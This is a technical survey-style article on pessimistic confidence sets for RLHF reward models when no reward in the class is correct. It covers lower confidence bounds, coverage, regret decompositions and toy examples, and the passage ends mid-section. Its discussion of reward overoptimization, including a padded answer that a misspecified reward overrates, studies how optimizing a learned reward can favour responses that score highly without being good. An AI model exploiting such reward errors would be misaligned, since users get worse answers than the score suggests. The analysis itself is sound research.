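# Pessimistic confidence sets for reward models when no reward in the class is correct

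## Background: learning a reward from comparisons and being pessimistic about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from these choices to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this method as the standard approach to comparison data.

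The learned score is only an estimate, so searching for high scores tends to find places where the estimate is too high. Some methods, called pessimistic, guard against this by keeping a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They value each policy (a rule for choosing responses) by the least favourable reward in the set, then choose the policy whose worst value is highest. The proofs for these methods assume that the true reward is one of the functions the learner can fit. Human preferences may not satisfy that assumption, so the question is which guarantees still hold when they don't.

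### From comparisons to a reward

Most work on comparisons starts from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin of the comparison. y wins 50% of the time when the margin is 0, 52.5% when it is 0.1, and 73% when it is 1.

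The learner starts with a reward class, the set of reward functions it can fit, such as all linear functions of some fixed features or all functions a given network can represent. It then fits a reward by maximum likelihood, the method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for reward models. Each reward in the class assigns a probability to the choices the annotators made, and the learner keeps the reward that makes this probability highest.

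Realizability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the reward class. When this assumption fails, the class is misspecified, and every reward in it is wrong somewhere. If the class is rich enough, more data corrects most errors in the fitted reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves, under its own conditions, that the fitted reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant as comparisons accumulate.

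The value J(π, r) of a policy π under a reward r is the average of r(x, y) over prompts x and the responses y that π gives to them. A greedy learner maximizes J under the fitted reward without allowing for errors in it. This can lead to overoptimization, in which the learned reward rises while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they found that the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the initial model, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

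A wrong reward does not always produce that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may also improve steadily, fall at once, or fall and then recover. It also notes the trivial case of a learned reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere, which does no harm because it still ranks all responses correctly. Errors do harm when they favour the responses that optimization selects. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, which have baseline probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A spurious component in the reward causes the rare, worst response to score highest. The reward still correlates positively with acceptability on ordinary samples, but strong optimization moves probability onto the bad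 response.

### Lower confidence bounds and coverage

An optimizer tends to choose actions whose rewards it has overestimated. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why with a bandit, a problem with a single situation and a few actions to choose from. The learner estimates each action's reward by averaging noisy observations, so an action with N observations has an error of about 1/√N. Suppose every action is truly worth 0. Each estimate is right on average, but a greedy learner picks the action with the largest estimate, which tends to be one with only one or two observations. Jin and colleagues call this a "spurious correlation" between the choice of action and the error in its estimate, because both depend on the same data.

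Their remedy is to subtract from each estimate a penalty at least as large as its likely error. In a bandit, this means choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains. More generally, the learner forms a confidence set of the rewards it considers plausible after seeing the data, and a policy's LCB is its lowest value under any reward in that set. Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the optimal policy's penalty, so penalties on bad policies do not affect the bound.

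Pessimistic learning requires less coverage from the data than greedy learning does. Coverage is how well the data represent the responses that a given policy produces. The crudest measure of it is a density ratio, which is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of the policy's probability for a response divided by the data's probability for it. A ratio of 1 is perfect coverage, and an infinite ratio means that the policy gives responses that never occur in the data. The standard guarantees for greedy learning require good coverage of every candidate policy, because a poorly covered one might look best by luck, while pessimistic learning requires good coverage only of the policy whose performance we want to match.

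### Why values need a reference policy

Comparisons give no information about absolute reward. Adding to r any term b(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every margin, and therefore every Bradley-Terry probability, unchanged; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the short proof. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that comparisons determine the margins among a fixed list of items only if chains of comparisons connect them all. If annotators compare poems only with other poems, the data give no basis for ranking a poem against a computer program.

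The free term b(x) does not harm a greedy learner. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that it also does not change the optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective, which subtracts a penalty for diverging from an initial model. They therefore assume a weaker form of realizability, in which the class needs to contain the true reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt alone.

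If the additive constant in each reward is left free, a pessimistic learner's choice of policy can depend on it, even though no comparison can reveal it. Suppose a confidence set contains only two rewards, r₁ and r₂, which fit the data equally well and differ by less than 10 everywhere. Adding 10 to r₁ does not change its fit, but r₂ then gives every policy the lower value, so the worst case depends on r₂ alone. Subtracting 10 from r₁ instead makes the worst case depend on r₁ alone.

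The cure is to measure values against a reference policy π₀, a known policy and usually the one that produced the data:

V(π, r) = J(π, r) − J(π₀, r).

V(π, r) subtracts the reference policy's expected reward from that of π, so any term in r that depends only on the prompt cancels. The lower confidence bound (LCB) of π is the minimum of V(π, r) over the rewards r in the confidence set. The reference policy's LCB is exactly 0 for any confidence set.

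### The ellipsoid

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a linear reward class. A known map φ turns each prompt x and response y into a vector of d features, and the reward is r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ for some weight vector θ. In a language model, φ can be the pretrained network without its last layer. The feature vectors have length at most L. The weight vectors have length at most B, and their entries sum to zero.

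Maximum likelihood gives an estimate θ̂. How far it may lie from the true weights θ* depends on the direction. Let zᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and set

Σ = (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)/n.

The quantity uᵀΣu is large when the paired responses often differ along direction u, and it is zero when they never do. Zhu and colleagues prove that under realizability, with probability at least 1 − δ,

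√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ β, where β = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here C is a universal constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The confidence set consists of all permitted weight vectors within this distance of θ̂. It is an ellipsoid of radius β, short in the directions the data cover and long in the others. Choosing λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms under the root equal, and β then shrinks as 1/√n.

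γ is the smallest slope of σ over the margins that the class allows. Where σ is nearly flat, large changes in margin barely change the probabilities, so the data give poor estimates of the margins. The lemma states γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), but its proof lets margins run from −2LB to 2LB and has 2LB in the exponents instead of LB. Using the proof's version, 1/γ is, by hand calculation, about 9.5 for LB = 1 and about 405 for LB = 3. The radius therefore grows very fast with the range of rewards in the class.

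The worst case over an ellipsoid has a closed form. Let u(π) be the average feature vector of π's responses minus a fixed reference vector v, for instance the average feature vector of π₀. Then

LCB(π) = ⟨θ̂, u(π)⟩ − β·√(u(π)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π)).

The first term is the estimated advantage over the reference, and the second is the penalty. (Strictly, the formula is the minimum over the whole ellipsoid. Removing weight vectors longer than B can only raise that minimum, so the formula stays a valid lower bound.)

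Zhu and colleagues show why v matters using two responses with feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them give information only about the second weight. With v = 0, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as λ goes to 0, because its feature vector has a component about which the comparisons give no information. With v = (1, 0), that component cancels, and the factor multiplying β is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

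Under realizability, the policy π̂ with the highest LCB satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ 2β·√(u(π*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π*)),

where r* is the true reward and π* its optimal policy. The factor after 2β is a coverage coefficient: small when the data often contain feature differences like those between π* and the reference, and large when they do not. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, restate the bound with an explicit reference policy and with any comparison policy in the place of π*. The rate is about as good as it can be. Among problems whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ, Zhu and colleagues show, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some of them.

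### The version space

Ellipsoidal confidence sets suit linear rewards. The FREEHAND algorithm, from *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), handles general reward classes. In that paper, annotators compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and a single response to a prompt is the one-step case.

Let ℓ(r) be the log-likelihood of all n comparisons under reward r, and let r̂ be the reward in the class G with the highest ℓ. FREEHAND keeps

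{ r in G : ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ζ }.

The set of all rewards whose fit is within a fixed distance ζ of the best fit is called a version space, and ζ is its slack. The algorithm then returns the policy that maximizes the minimum of V(π, r) over this set.

The slack is ζ = c·log(M/δ), where c is a universal constant and M measures the size of the class. M is a bracketing number, the number of pairs of lower and upper bounds, each pair 1/n apart, needed to enclose every preference model the class can express. A finite class needs at most one pair per reward. For a linear class, log M grows roughly as d·log n. The slack limits the total shortfall over all n comparisons, so the average shortfall allowed per comparison shrinks roughly as 1/n. This small slack is enough under realizability because other rewards can then fit the data better than the true one only by chance, and Zhan and colleagues prove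 that with high probability this advantage is at most ζ.

For every reward in the confidence set, the mean squared difference between its margins and the true margins over the data is at most a constant times κ²·log(M/δ)/n. Here κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ, so it has the same role as 1/γ in the ellipsoid.

To carry this over to a policy that behaves differently from the data, Zhan and colleagues define a coverage coefficient of their own. For each reward r in the class, take the amount by which r understates, on average, the true margin between a response from π and a response from π₀. Divide by the root mean square of r's margin errors on the pairs in the data. The coefficient C(π) is the largest such ratio over the class, or 0 if no ratio is positive. Their guarantee, again under realizability and with probability at least 1 − δ, is that for every target policy π

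J(π, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ C(π)·κ·√(c′·log(M/δ)/n),

with c′ another universal constant. If one of the two responses in each pair comes from π₀, then C(π) is at most the square root of the density ratio between π and the source of the other response. It can be far smaller when the class is simple. In the linear case, a version of the coefficient computed on the sample recovers the sample size of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

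For π = π₀ the understated margin is zero, so C(π₀) = 0 and the bound becomes J(π₀, r*) ≤ J(π̂, r*). With high probability, the pessimistic policy is therefore no worse than the reference, however little data there is. Finding the max-min policy is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor fit and alternating gradient steps for policy and reward.

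### Where greedy maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues also show that a greedy learner can fail on a problem that pessimism solves, with a correct reward class in both cases. Their bandit has four actions with these features and, for true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9), these rewards:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
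| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one comparison of a₂ with a₃. Only the last one bears directly on the first weight. With probability σ(−1), about 27%, the annotator picks a₂, the worse action. The fitted first weight is then typically positive, which raises a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, so the greedy learner picks a₁ or a₂ and incurs a loss of at least 1. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ cannot help, since they concern only the second weight. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the expected loss for every n > 1, although one step of the proof assumes n > 500.

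With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n. The closed-form LCB shows why. With a₃ as the reference and λ close to 0, the penalty on a₂ is β√n, which does not shrink as n grows, because β falls as 1/√n while the share of informative comparisons falls as 1/n. The penalty on a₄ is close to β. The pessimistic learner therefore stays with a₃, at a loss of 0.1, until β is small enough that a₄'s advantage outweighs its penalty.

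*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later showed that pessimism is not always needed. It studies the objective that RLHF uses in practice, which is reward minus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any candidate reward gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. Responses that are rare under the reference policy therefore stay fairly rare, and good coverage of the reference policy is enough. Greedy maximum likelihood then comes within ε of the optimum once the number of comparisons reaches 6η·e^(2η+1) times a coverage coefficient times log(M/δ)/ε, where M is the number of rewards in the class. The factor 6η·e^(2η+1) is about 120 for η = 1 and about 1.8 million for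 η = 5, so the guarantee requires far more comparisons as the KL penalty weakens. The result also assumes realizability.

### Two wrong rewards

A toy problem illustrates misspecification. There is one prompt and one reference response, whose reward is 0. Each comparison pairs the reference response with another response, which is type A in 4% of comparisons and type B in the other 96%. The annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward class has only two members, "flat" and "spiked", and both correctly give the reference response a reward of 0.

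| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons | 4% | 96% |
| True reward | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Reward under flat | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reward under spiked | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| True chance of beating the reference | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Chance under flat | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Chance under spiked | 57.4% | 42.6% |

The reference policy always gives the reference response, and no policy does better. A learner that relies on the flat reward keeps this policy, while one that relies on the spiked reward switches to type A and loses 0.1 in reward. Type A responses are rare in the data, but the density ratio between a policy that always gives them and the source of the non-reference responses is still finite, at 1/0.04 = 25. The flat reward gets the values of both types wrong but always ranks them correctly against the reference. The spiked reward is exactly right in 96% of comparisons and has the wrong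 sign in the other 4%.

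## What the guarantee needs from the confidence set

The proofs for the ellipsoid and the version space use the same short argument, and only one step of it relies on the true reward being in the confidence set. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) give this argument in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* for linear rewards that the learner observes directly, with noise. It also works for comparisons if all values are relative to a reference policy.

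### Three terms

Write R for the confidence set, r* for the true reward and π̂ for the policy with the highest LCB. Let π† be a comparison policy, meaning any policy whose performance we want to match. The regret of π̂ is the amount of true reward by which it falls short of π†. It splits exactly into three terms,

J(π†, r*) − J(π̂, r*) = U + M + O, where

- U = V(π†, r*) − LCB(π†) is the underestimation of the comparison policy,
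- M = LCB(π†) − LCB(π̂) compares the two lower bounds,
- O = LCB(π̂) − V(π̂, r*) is the overestimation of the chosen policy.

M is never positive if π† is one of the policies considered and the maximization is exact, because π̂ then has the highest LCB of those policies. If an approximate search stops at a policy whose LCB is τ below the highest, M can be as large as τ.

Under realizability, r* is in R, so the minimum that defines LCB(π̂) cannot exceed V(π̂, r*). O is therefore at most zero, and the regret is at most U. Zhan and colleagues drop the overestimation term O this way, then bound U with their coverage coefficient.

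Li and colleagues turn the two requirements into a definition. A confidence set is "pessimism-valid" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true weights and all its members lie within a distance β of them. Their regret bound is β times a norm of the comparison policy's average feature vector. The formula therefore includes the size of the set but omits the requirement that the set contain the true weights.

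Other pessimistic guarantees have the same hidden premise. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the regret bound depends only on the optimal policy's estimation error, but the proposition holds on the event that the error bounds are valid for every policy in the class. Jin and colleagues need their penalty to cover the estimation error in both directions for all states and actions. It must cover estimates that are too high so that the chosen policy is not overestimated, and estimates that are too low to limit how much the optimal policy is underestimated. They call their theorem for linear problems "assumption-free" because it needs no coverage assumption, but it still assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the known features.

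### When the true reward is missing

The next bound is a short derivation, not a theorem from these papers. Let

η = min over r in R of [V(π̂, r) − V(π̂, r*)].

This is the smallest overestimate of the chosen policy, relative to the reference, by any member of the set. (It has nothing to do with the KL weight in the result of Wu, Yang and colleagues.) Since V(π̂, r*) does not depend on r, η is the same number as O. Call U the width of the set at π†. Because M is at most zero,

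J(π†, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ width at π† + η.

The bound holds for any reward class, however the learner built the set. η may be negative, in which case it lowers the bound.

Under realizability, the width is at most the spread of the set at π†, which the learner can compute as the highest value of V(π†, r) over R minus the lowest. If no reward in the class is correct, every reward in R may undervalue π†, and then the width exceeds the spread. For example, a set with a single reward has zero spread at every policy, however wrong that reward is.

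The two parts of the bound also conflict, since a smaller confidence set can improve one and worsen the other. Li and colleagues compare confidence sets of different shapes around the same least-squares estimate. After rescaling the weights by the data's covariance, one of the sets is a ball (the ellipsoid again) and another is a box. Their regret bound for the box is never worse than for the ball, and with d features it can be smaller by a factor of √d. With 100 features, for example, it is ten times smaller if the comparison policy's rescaled feature vector has only one nonzero entry. But with their radii the box lies inside the ball, so any given policy's lowest value over the box is at least as high as over the ball. This does no harm under realizability, but if the class is wrong, the box may exclude the members that did not overestimate that policy.

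### Three conditions on the set

Three properties of a confidence set are easy to confuse here:

| What R contains | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The true reward | η ≤ 0, whichever policy the learner chooses |
| A close approximator, with every margin within ε of the true one | η ≤ ε, whichever policy the learner chooses |
| A reward that does not overestimate π̂ relative to π₀ | η ≤ 0 for this π̂ |

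The second line follows because V(π̂, r) is an average of margins between responses from π̂ and responses from π₀. If each margin is off by at most ε, so is the average. Only the last condition is needed to remove the overestimation term. A reward that satisfies it can still be wrong about every response, as long as it does not overestimate the value of one particular policy by too much.

The toy problem with the flat and spiked rewards shows how weak the condition is. Suppose first that the set contains both rewards, leaving aside whether the data would keep them there. The flat reward gives every policy other than the reference a negative value, so the learner stays with the reference policy, which is optimal.

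If the flat reward were −5 for both types of response instead of −0.2, its margins against the reference response would be off by 4.9 and 4.7. The learner would still make the right choice, because this reward also gives every departure from the reference a negative value.

The absurd reward also increases the width. If type A were truly worth +0.4, the absurd reward would still keep the learner at the reference, with a regret of 0.4, and the width at the policy that always gives type A would be 5.4. Adding a sufficiently pessimistic reward to a set always makes η harmless, but it can also make the bound useless.

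Different members of the confidence set can limit the overestimate for different policies. In the original toy problem, the flat reward is 0.1 too high for type B and the spiked reward is 0.4 too high for type A. Yet for any policy, the lower of the two values exceeds the true value by at most about 0.07. The worst case is a policy that gives type A one time in six and type B otherwise.

If η ≤ 0 held for all policies at once, it would not matter which one the optimizer selects. But that condition is nearly as strong as realizability. This too is a derivation, for finitely many prompts, responses and rewards. If each policy has some member of R that does not overestimate it, then by the minimax theorem a single weighted average of the members overestimates no policy.

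Suppose also that the reference policy π₀ gives every response some probability. Then this average must equal the true reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. If its error varied between responses to some prompt, the largest error would exceed the average error under π₀, and the average reward would overestimate a policy that always gave the response with the largest error. So the true reward must be a mixture of rewards in the set, up to that term, though it need not be in the set itself. The condition is much weaker than realizability only because it concerns one policy.

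### An overestimate that every member shares

A class fails the condition when it cannot express the difference between responses that deserve a high reward and responses that merely resemble them. Take a single prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Extra pages | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer (the reference) | 0 | 0 |
| Informative answer | 1 | 1 |
| Padded answer | 2 | −0.5 |

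The reward class contains only multiples of the number of extra pages, r = θ × pages. All the data compare the short answer with the informative one, and θ = 1 is exactly right for those two.

Suppose the confidence set is all θ from 0.8 to 1.2. The informative answer's LCB is 0.8 and the padded answer's is 1.6, so the pessimistic learner always gives the padded answer. Even the reward function in the set that rates the padded answer lowest overestimates it by 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, which is η. When the padded answer is compared with the informative one, U is 0.2, M is −0.8 and O is 2.1, which add up to the true regret of 1.5.

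As more data shrinks the set towards θ = 1, the LCB of the padded answer rises to 2 and η rises to 2.5, while the width at the informative answer falls to zero. Taking the minimum over many rewards does not help when they all share the same error, and separately trained reward models may also share errors.

### No worse than the reference, up to η

Without realizability, the promise that a pessimistic policy is no worse than the reference weakens by η. The reference policy's LCB is still zero, so the highest LCB is at least zero. Hence, by the definition of η,

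J(π̂, r*) − J(π₀, r*) = LCB(π̂) − η ≥ −η.

The equality (again a derivation) is more informative than the inequality because it shows that an overestimate causes no loss against the reference until it exceeds the advantage that the learner's lower bound assigns to the chosen policy. With only the spiked reward in the set, the toy learner switches to type A with an LCB of 0.3 and an η of 0.4, so it loses 0.1. In the padded-answer example, the loss is 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. The learner knows LCB(π̂) but cannot determine η from the confidence set, since η depends on the true reward.

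Work on offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset) uses the same subtraction for a different reason. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works with directly observed rewards, so absolute values are available, but it subtracts the value of the policy that collected the data to get a safety guarantee. Its lower bound on relative performance is exactly zero at that policy for every setting of its pessimism parameter. Under a realizability assumption, the learned policy is therefore never worse than the policy that collected the data, while pessimism about absolute values guarantees this only for some settings.

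*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to any reference policy, whether or not it collected the data. This helps in RLHF, where the policy one wants to improve on may not be the one that produced the compared responses. Choosing a different reference does not reduce the guarantee's dependence on η. The lower confidence bound (LCB) is always zero at the reference policy because that policy's value is subtracted from itself, but a positive LCB for another policy may not mean a real improvement when the reward class is misspecified.

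### Why coverage does not bound η

In the padded-answer example, the data cover the comparison policy perfectly. Each comparison includes the informative answer, the density ratio is 1, and the width at that policy shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. But this does not limit η, which depends on the rewards under whatever policy the optimizer selects.

Coverage measured in feature space does not reveal that padded answers are missing from the data. Length is the only feature here, and the ellipsoid's penalty for the padded answer is just twice the penalty for the informative one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes an advantage of such measures: they can stay finite when the density ratio is infinite, because the data need to cover only the directions in feature space that a policy uses. This is an advantage if the reward class is right, but if it is wrong,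 a small penalty may depend on an extrapolation that does not hold for the true reward.

Density-ratio coverage of the chosen policy would bound η. Suppose each comparison pairs a response from π₀ with one from a second source, and let D be the largest ratio of π̂'s probability for a response to the second source's probability for it. By the standard change-of-measure argument, any reward r in the set overestimates π̂ by at most √D times the root mean square of r's margin errors on the data. In the toy problem, the spiked reward is off by 0.4 on 4% of comparisons, so its root mean square error is 0.08. With D = 25, the bound is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, which equals the actual overestimate.

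Using this bound in a guarantee means assuming good coverage of every policy the optimizer might select, because nobody knows in advance which one it will select. Pessimism was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives the example of a tree in which each sequence of H choices among A actions leads to its own end point. Good coverage of every policy is impossible there, because for any data distribution, some policy has a density ratio of at least A^H, which is more than a million with two actions and 20 steps. Text generated token by token has the same branching structure.

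A KL penalty can limit the damage because it bounds the density ratio between the chosen policy and the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 1/5, the ratio is at most e⁵ ≈ 148. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, any member's overestimate is at most about 12 times its root mean square margin error. This bound is loose, and it grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

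The remaining problem differs from the spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues describe, which comes from sampling noise. When no reward in the class is correct, the optimizer can also select policies because the best available rewards overestimate them, even with infinite data.

### Pessimism over policies or over value functions

So far the learner has compared policies by their worst values. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) calls this policy-centric pessimism and contrasts it with value-centric pessimism. The paper studies problems with several steps, in which the learner keeps a confidence set of candidates for Q*, the function that gives the highest total reward obtainable after each action. A value-centric learner finds the candidate whose best achievable value is lowest, then follows the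 policy that is optimal for that candidate.

Their example has a single state, two actions and two candidates:

| Candidate | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The policy-centred learner picks x, because its worst value is 0.49 and y's is 0. It loses at most 0.02 by doing so. The value-centred learner compares the best value under each reward function, which is 1 under f₁ and 0.51 under f₂. It adopts f₂, where the best value is lower, and picks y. If f₁ is correct, it loses 1.

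Here the value-centred learner overestimates its chosen action by 0.51 even though the confidence set contains the true reward. Its rule ensures only that the adopted candidate's best value does not exceed the true best value. That bound involves the true value of the optimal policy, whereas the overestimation term involves the true value of the chosen policy. Realizability removes that term only if the learner also takes the minimum over the confidence set separately for each policy.

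The example slightly favours the policy-centred rule because the learner must commit to one action. Choosing x or y with equal probability is worth 0.5 under both candidates, so a max-min learner that may randomize prefers this mixture to x and loses 0.5 if f₁ is true. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference is y, action x could be 0.02 worse, so the learner stays with y and forgoes a possible gain of 1. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the width at x is then 1.02.

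Value-centred rules exist because a candidate for Q* gives the value of its own optimal policy but generally not the values of other policies. A reward model for single responses gives the value of any policy, as the average reward over that policy's responses, so the max-min rule is available.

When decisions take several steps, a small confidence set that contains the truth may not be enough. Liu and colleagues prove this with a class of only four functions, good coverage of the optimal policy and a standard closure condition on the class. The first action leads to one of two kinds of state, both with an optimal value of 1. In one kind, the action that appears in the data earns 1. In the other, it earns 0, and to earn 1 the learner would have to choose between two actions that never occur in the data, one of which earns −2. Since the candidates give both kinds of state the same value, the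 learner can't use them to tell which first action is safe. The two first actions differ in immediate reward by only Δ, and getting within ε of the optimum takes a number of samples of order (1/ε)·min(√S, 1/Δ²), where S is the number of states.

The remedy is to choose a distribution over policies that keeps the worst-case regret small, giving less weight to models that conflict with the confidence set on the states and actions their own optimal policies visit. The theorem for this rule still assumes that the true Q* is in the set.

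## Which wrong reward counts as the best one

If every reward in the class is wrong, we still want the learner to find the least wrong one. But "least wrong" has several meanings, and different meanings can lead to different rewards in the class.

### Four meanings of "best"

The uniformly best reward is the member of the class whose largest margin error is smallest, and that smallest value is the approximation error ε. This member is the most useful for a pessimistic guarantee because ε also bounds its error in every policy's value.

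Another candidate is the reward with the smallest average squared margin error on the data. Least squares converges to such a reward when the learner observes rewards directly. A large error on a rare comparison adds little to this average.

The best-fitting reward has the highest expected log-likelihood. Equivalently, it minimizes the average KL divergence between the annotators' true choice probabilities and the probabilities the reward predicts, so it is also called the KL projection.

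The last candidate is the reward with the smallest error in V(π, r) over the policies under consideration. Errors on different responses can cancel in this value. In the toy problem, the flat reward is 0.1 too low for type A and 0.1 too high for type B, so it gives exactly the right value for a policy that produces each type half the time.

By hand calculation, the two toy rewards score as follows (lower is better):

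| Error | Flat | Spiked |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin error | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average squared margin error on the data | 0.01 | 0.0064 |
| Average KL divergence on the data | 0.00123 | 0.00080 |
| Largest value error, all policies | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest value error, policies giving type A at most 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The first row includes only margins against the reference response because the data contain no others. For the margin between a type A and a type B response, the errors would be 0.2 and 0.4, so the order would stay the same.

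The flat reward is therefore the best approximation by largest error, and the spiked reward is the best by fit to the data. Under the value criterion, the best reward depends on which policies are allowed. If every policy is allowed, some policy always gives the response with the largest error, so the flat reward is best, as in the first row. If policies must stay close to the data, the spiked reward is more accurate.

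Squared error and KL divergence nearly always rank rewards the same way when margins are small. The divergence is then about one eighth of the squared error, because σ has a slope of 1/4 at zero. At large margins the rankings can differ. Suppose half the comparisons have a true margin of 0 and half have a true margin of 4. Reward A predicts margins of 0.5 and 4, and reward B predicts 0 and 5. On the comparisons each gets wrong, A has the smaller squared error (0.25 against 1) but the larger KL divergence (0.031 against 0.007). B's divergence is small because overestimating the margin by a full point only raises the predicted probability from 98.2% to 99.3%, which hardly affects the likelihood.

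### What maximum likelihood converges to

Maximum likelihood converges to the KL projection. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the toy problem, the learner therefore converges to the spiked reward as the data grows. The spiked reward's expected log-likelihood advantage over the flat reward is about 0.00043 per comparison, or 4.3 per 10,000 comparisons, so a confidence set with a fixed slack eventually excludes the flat reward.

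The weights depend on how people collected the data, not on what annotators want. If type A made up 7% of the toy comparisons instead of 4%, the flat reward would fit better (the threshold is about 6%). Under realizability the weights wouldn't matter, because the true reward fits best under any of them.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a sharper example. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's log-probabilities, relative to those of the initial policy, act as an implicit reward, so limiting the policy class also limits the reward class. In the example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the class contains only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If most comparisons pair the first response with the third, the fit pushes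 α close to 1. The learned reward then ranks the first response above the second, even though the second is better. With a strong enough KL penalty, the trained policy is worse than the uniform policy it started from. This happens even with unlimited data and annotators who follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

The uniformly best reward in that class minimizes the largest of the three margin errors, |α − 1|, |α + 2| and |2α + 1|. The minimum is at α = −0.5, where the largest error is 1.5, compared with 3 at α = 1. The reward at α = −0.5 correctly ranks the second response first. The class therefore contains a reward that identifies the best response, but whether maximum likelihood finds it depends on the counts of each pair.

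Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute overoptimization to a change in which reward fits best. The reward model converges to the best fit on pairs of responses from the initial policy. As training changes the policy, a different member of the class would fit pairs from the current policy better, and no amount of data from the initial policy corrects this. They reweight the old comparisons by how much more likely the current policy is to produce them than the initial policy, then refit the reward. This improved results on a summarization task and a chatbot task. In effect, it moves the target from the second and third meanings of "best" towards the fourth, although they don't claim that the process must reach the optimal policy. The method also needs comparisons that resemble what the current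 policy produces, because its error bound grows with the largest weight.

The regret of the projection remains even after all sampling error is gone. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split the expected regret of a fitted reward into the regret of the best-fitting parameter, a variance term, and a smaller remainder. Their method reduces the variance term but leaves the first term unchanged. In the toy problem, with a greedy learner and no KL penalty, the first term is 0.1.

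### How far apart the two can be

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gap between the uniformly best function and the best fit can be large in general. They study ordinary regression with squared loss, where the training and test distributions differ but the target function stays the same. C is the largest ratio of the test density to the training density.

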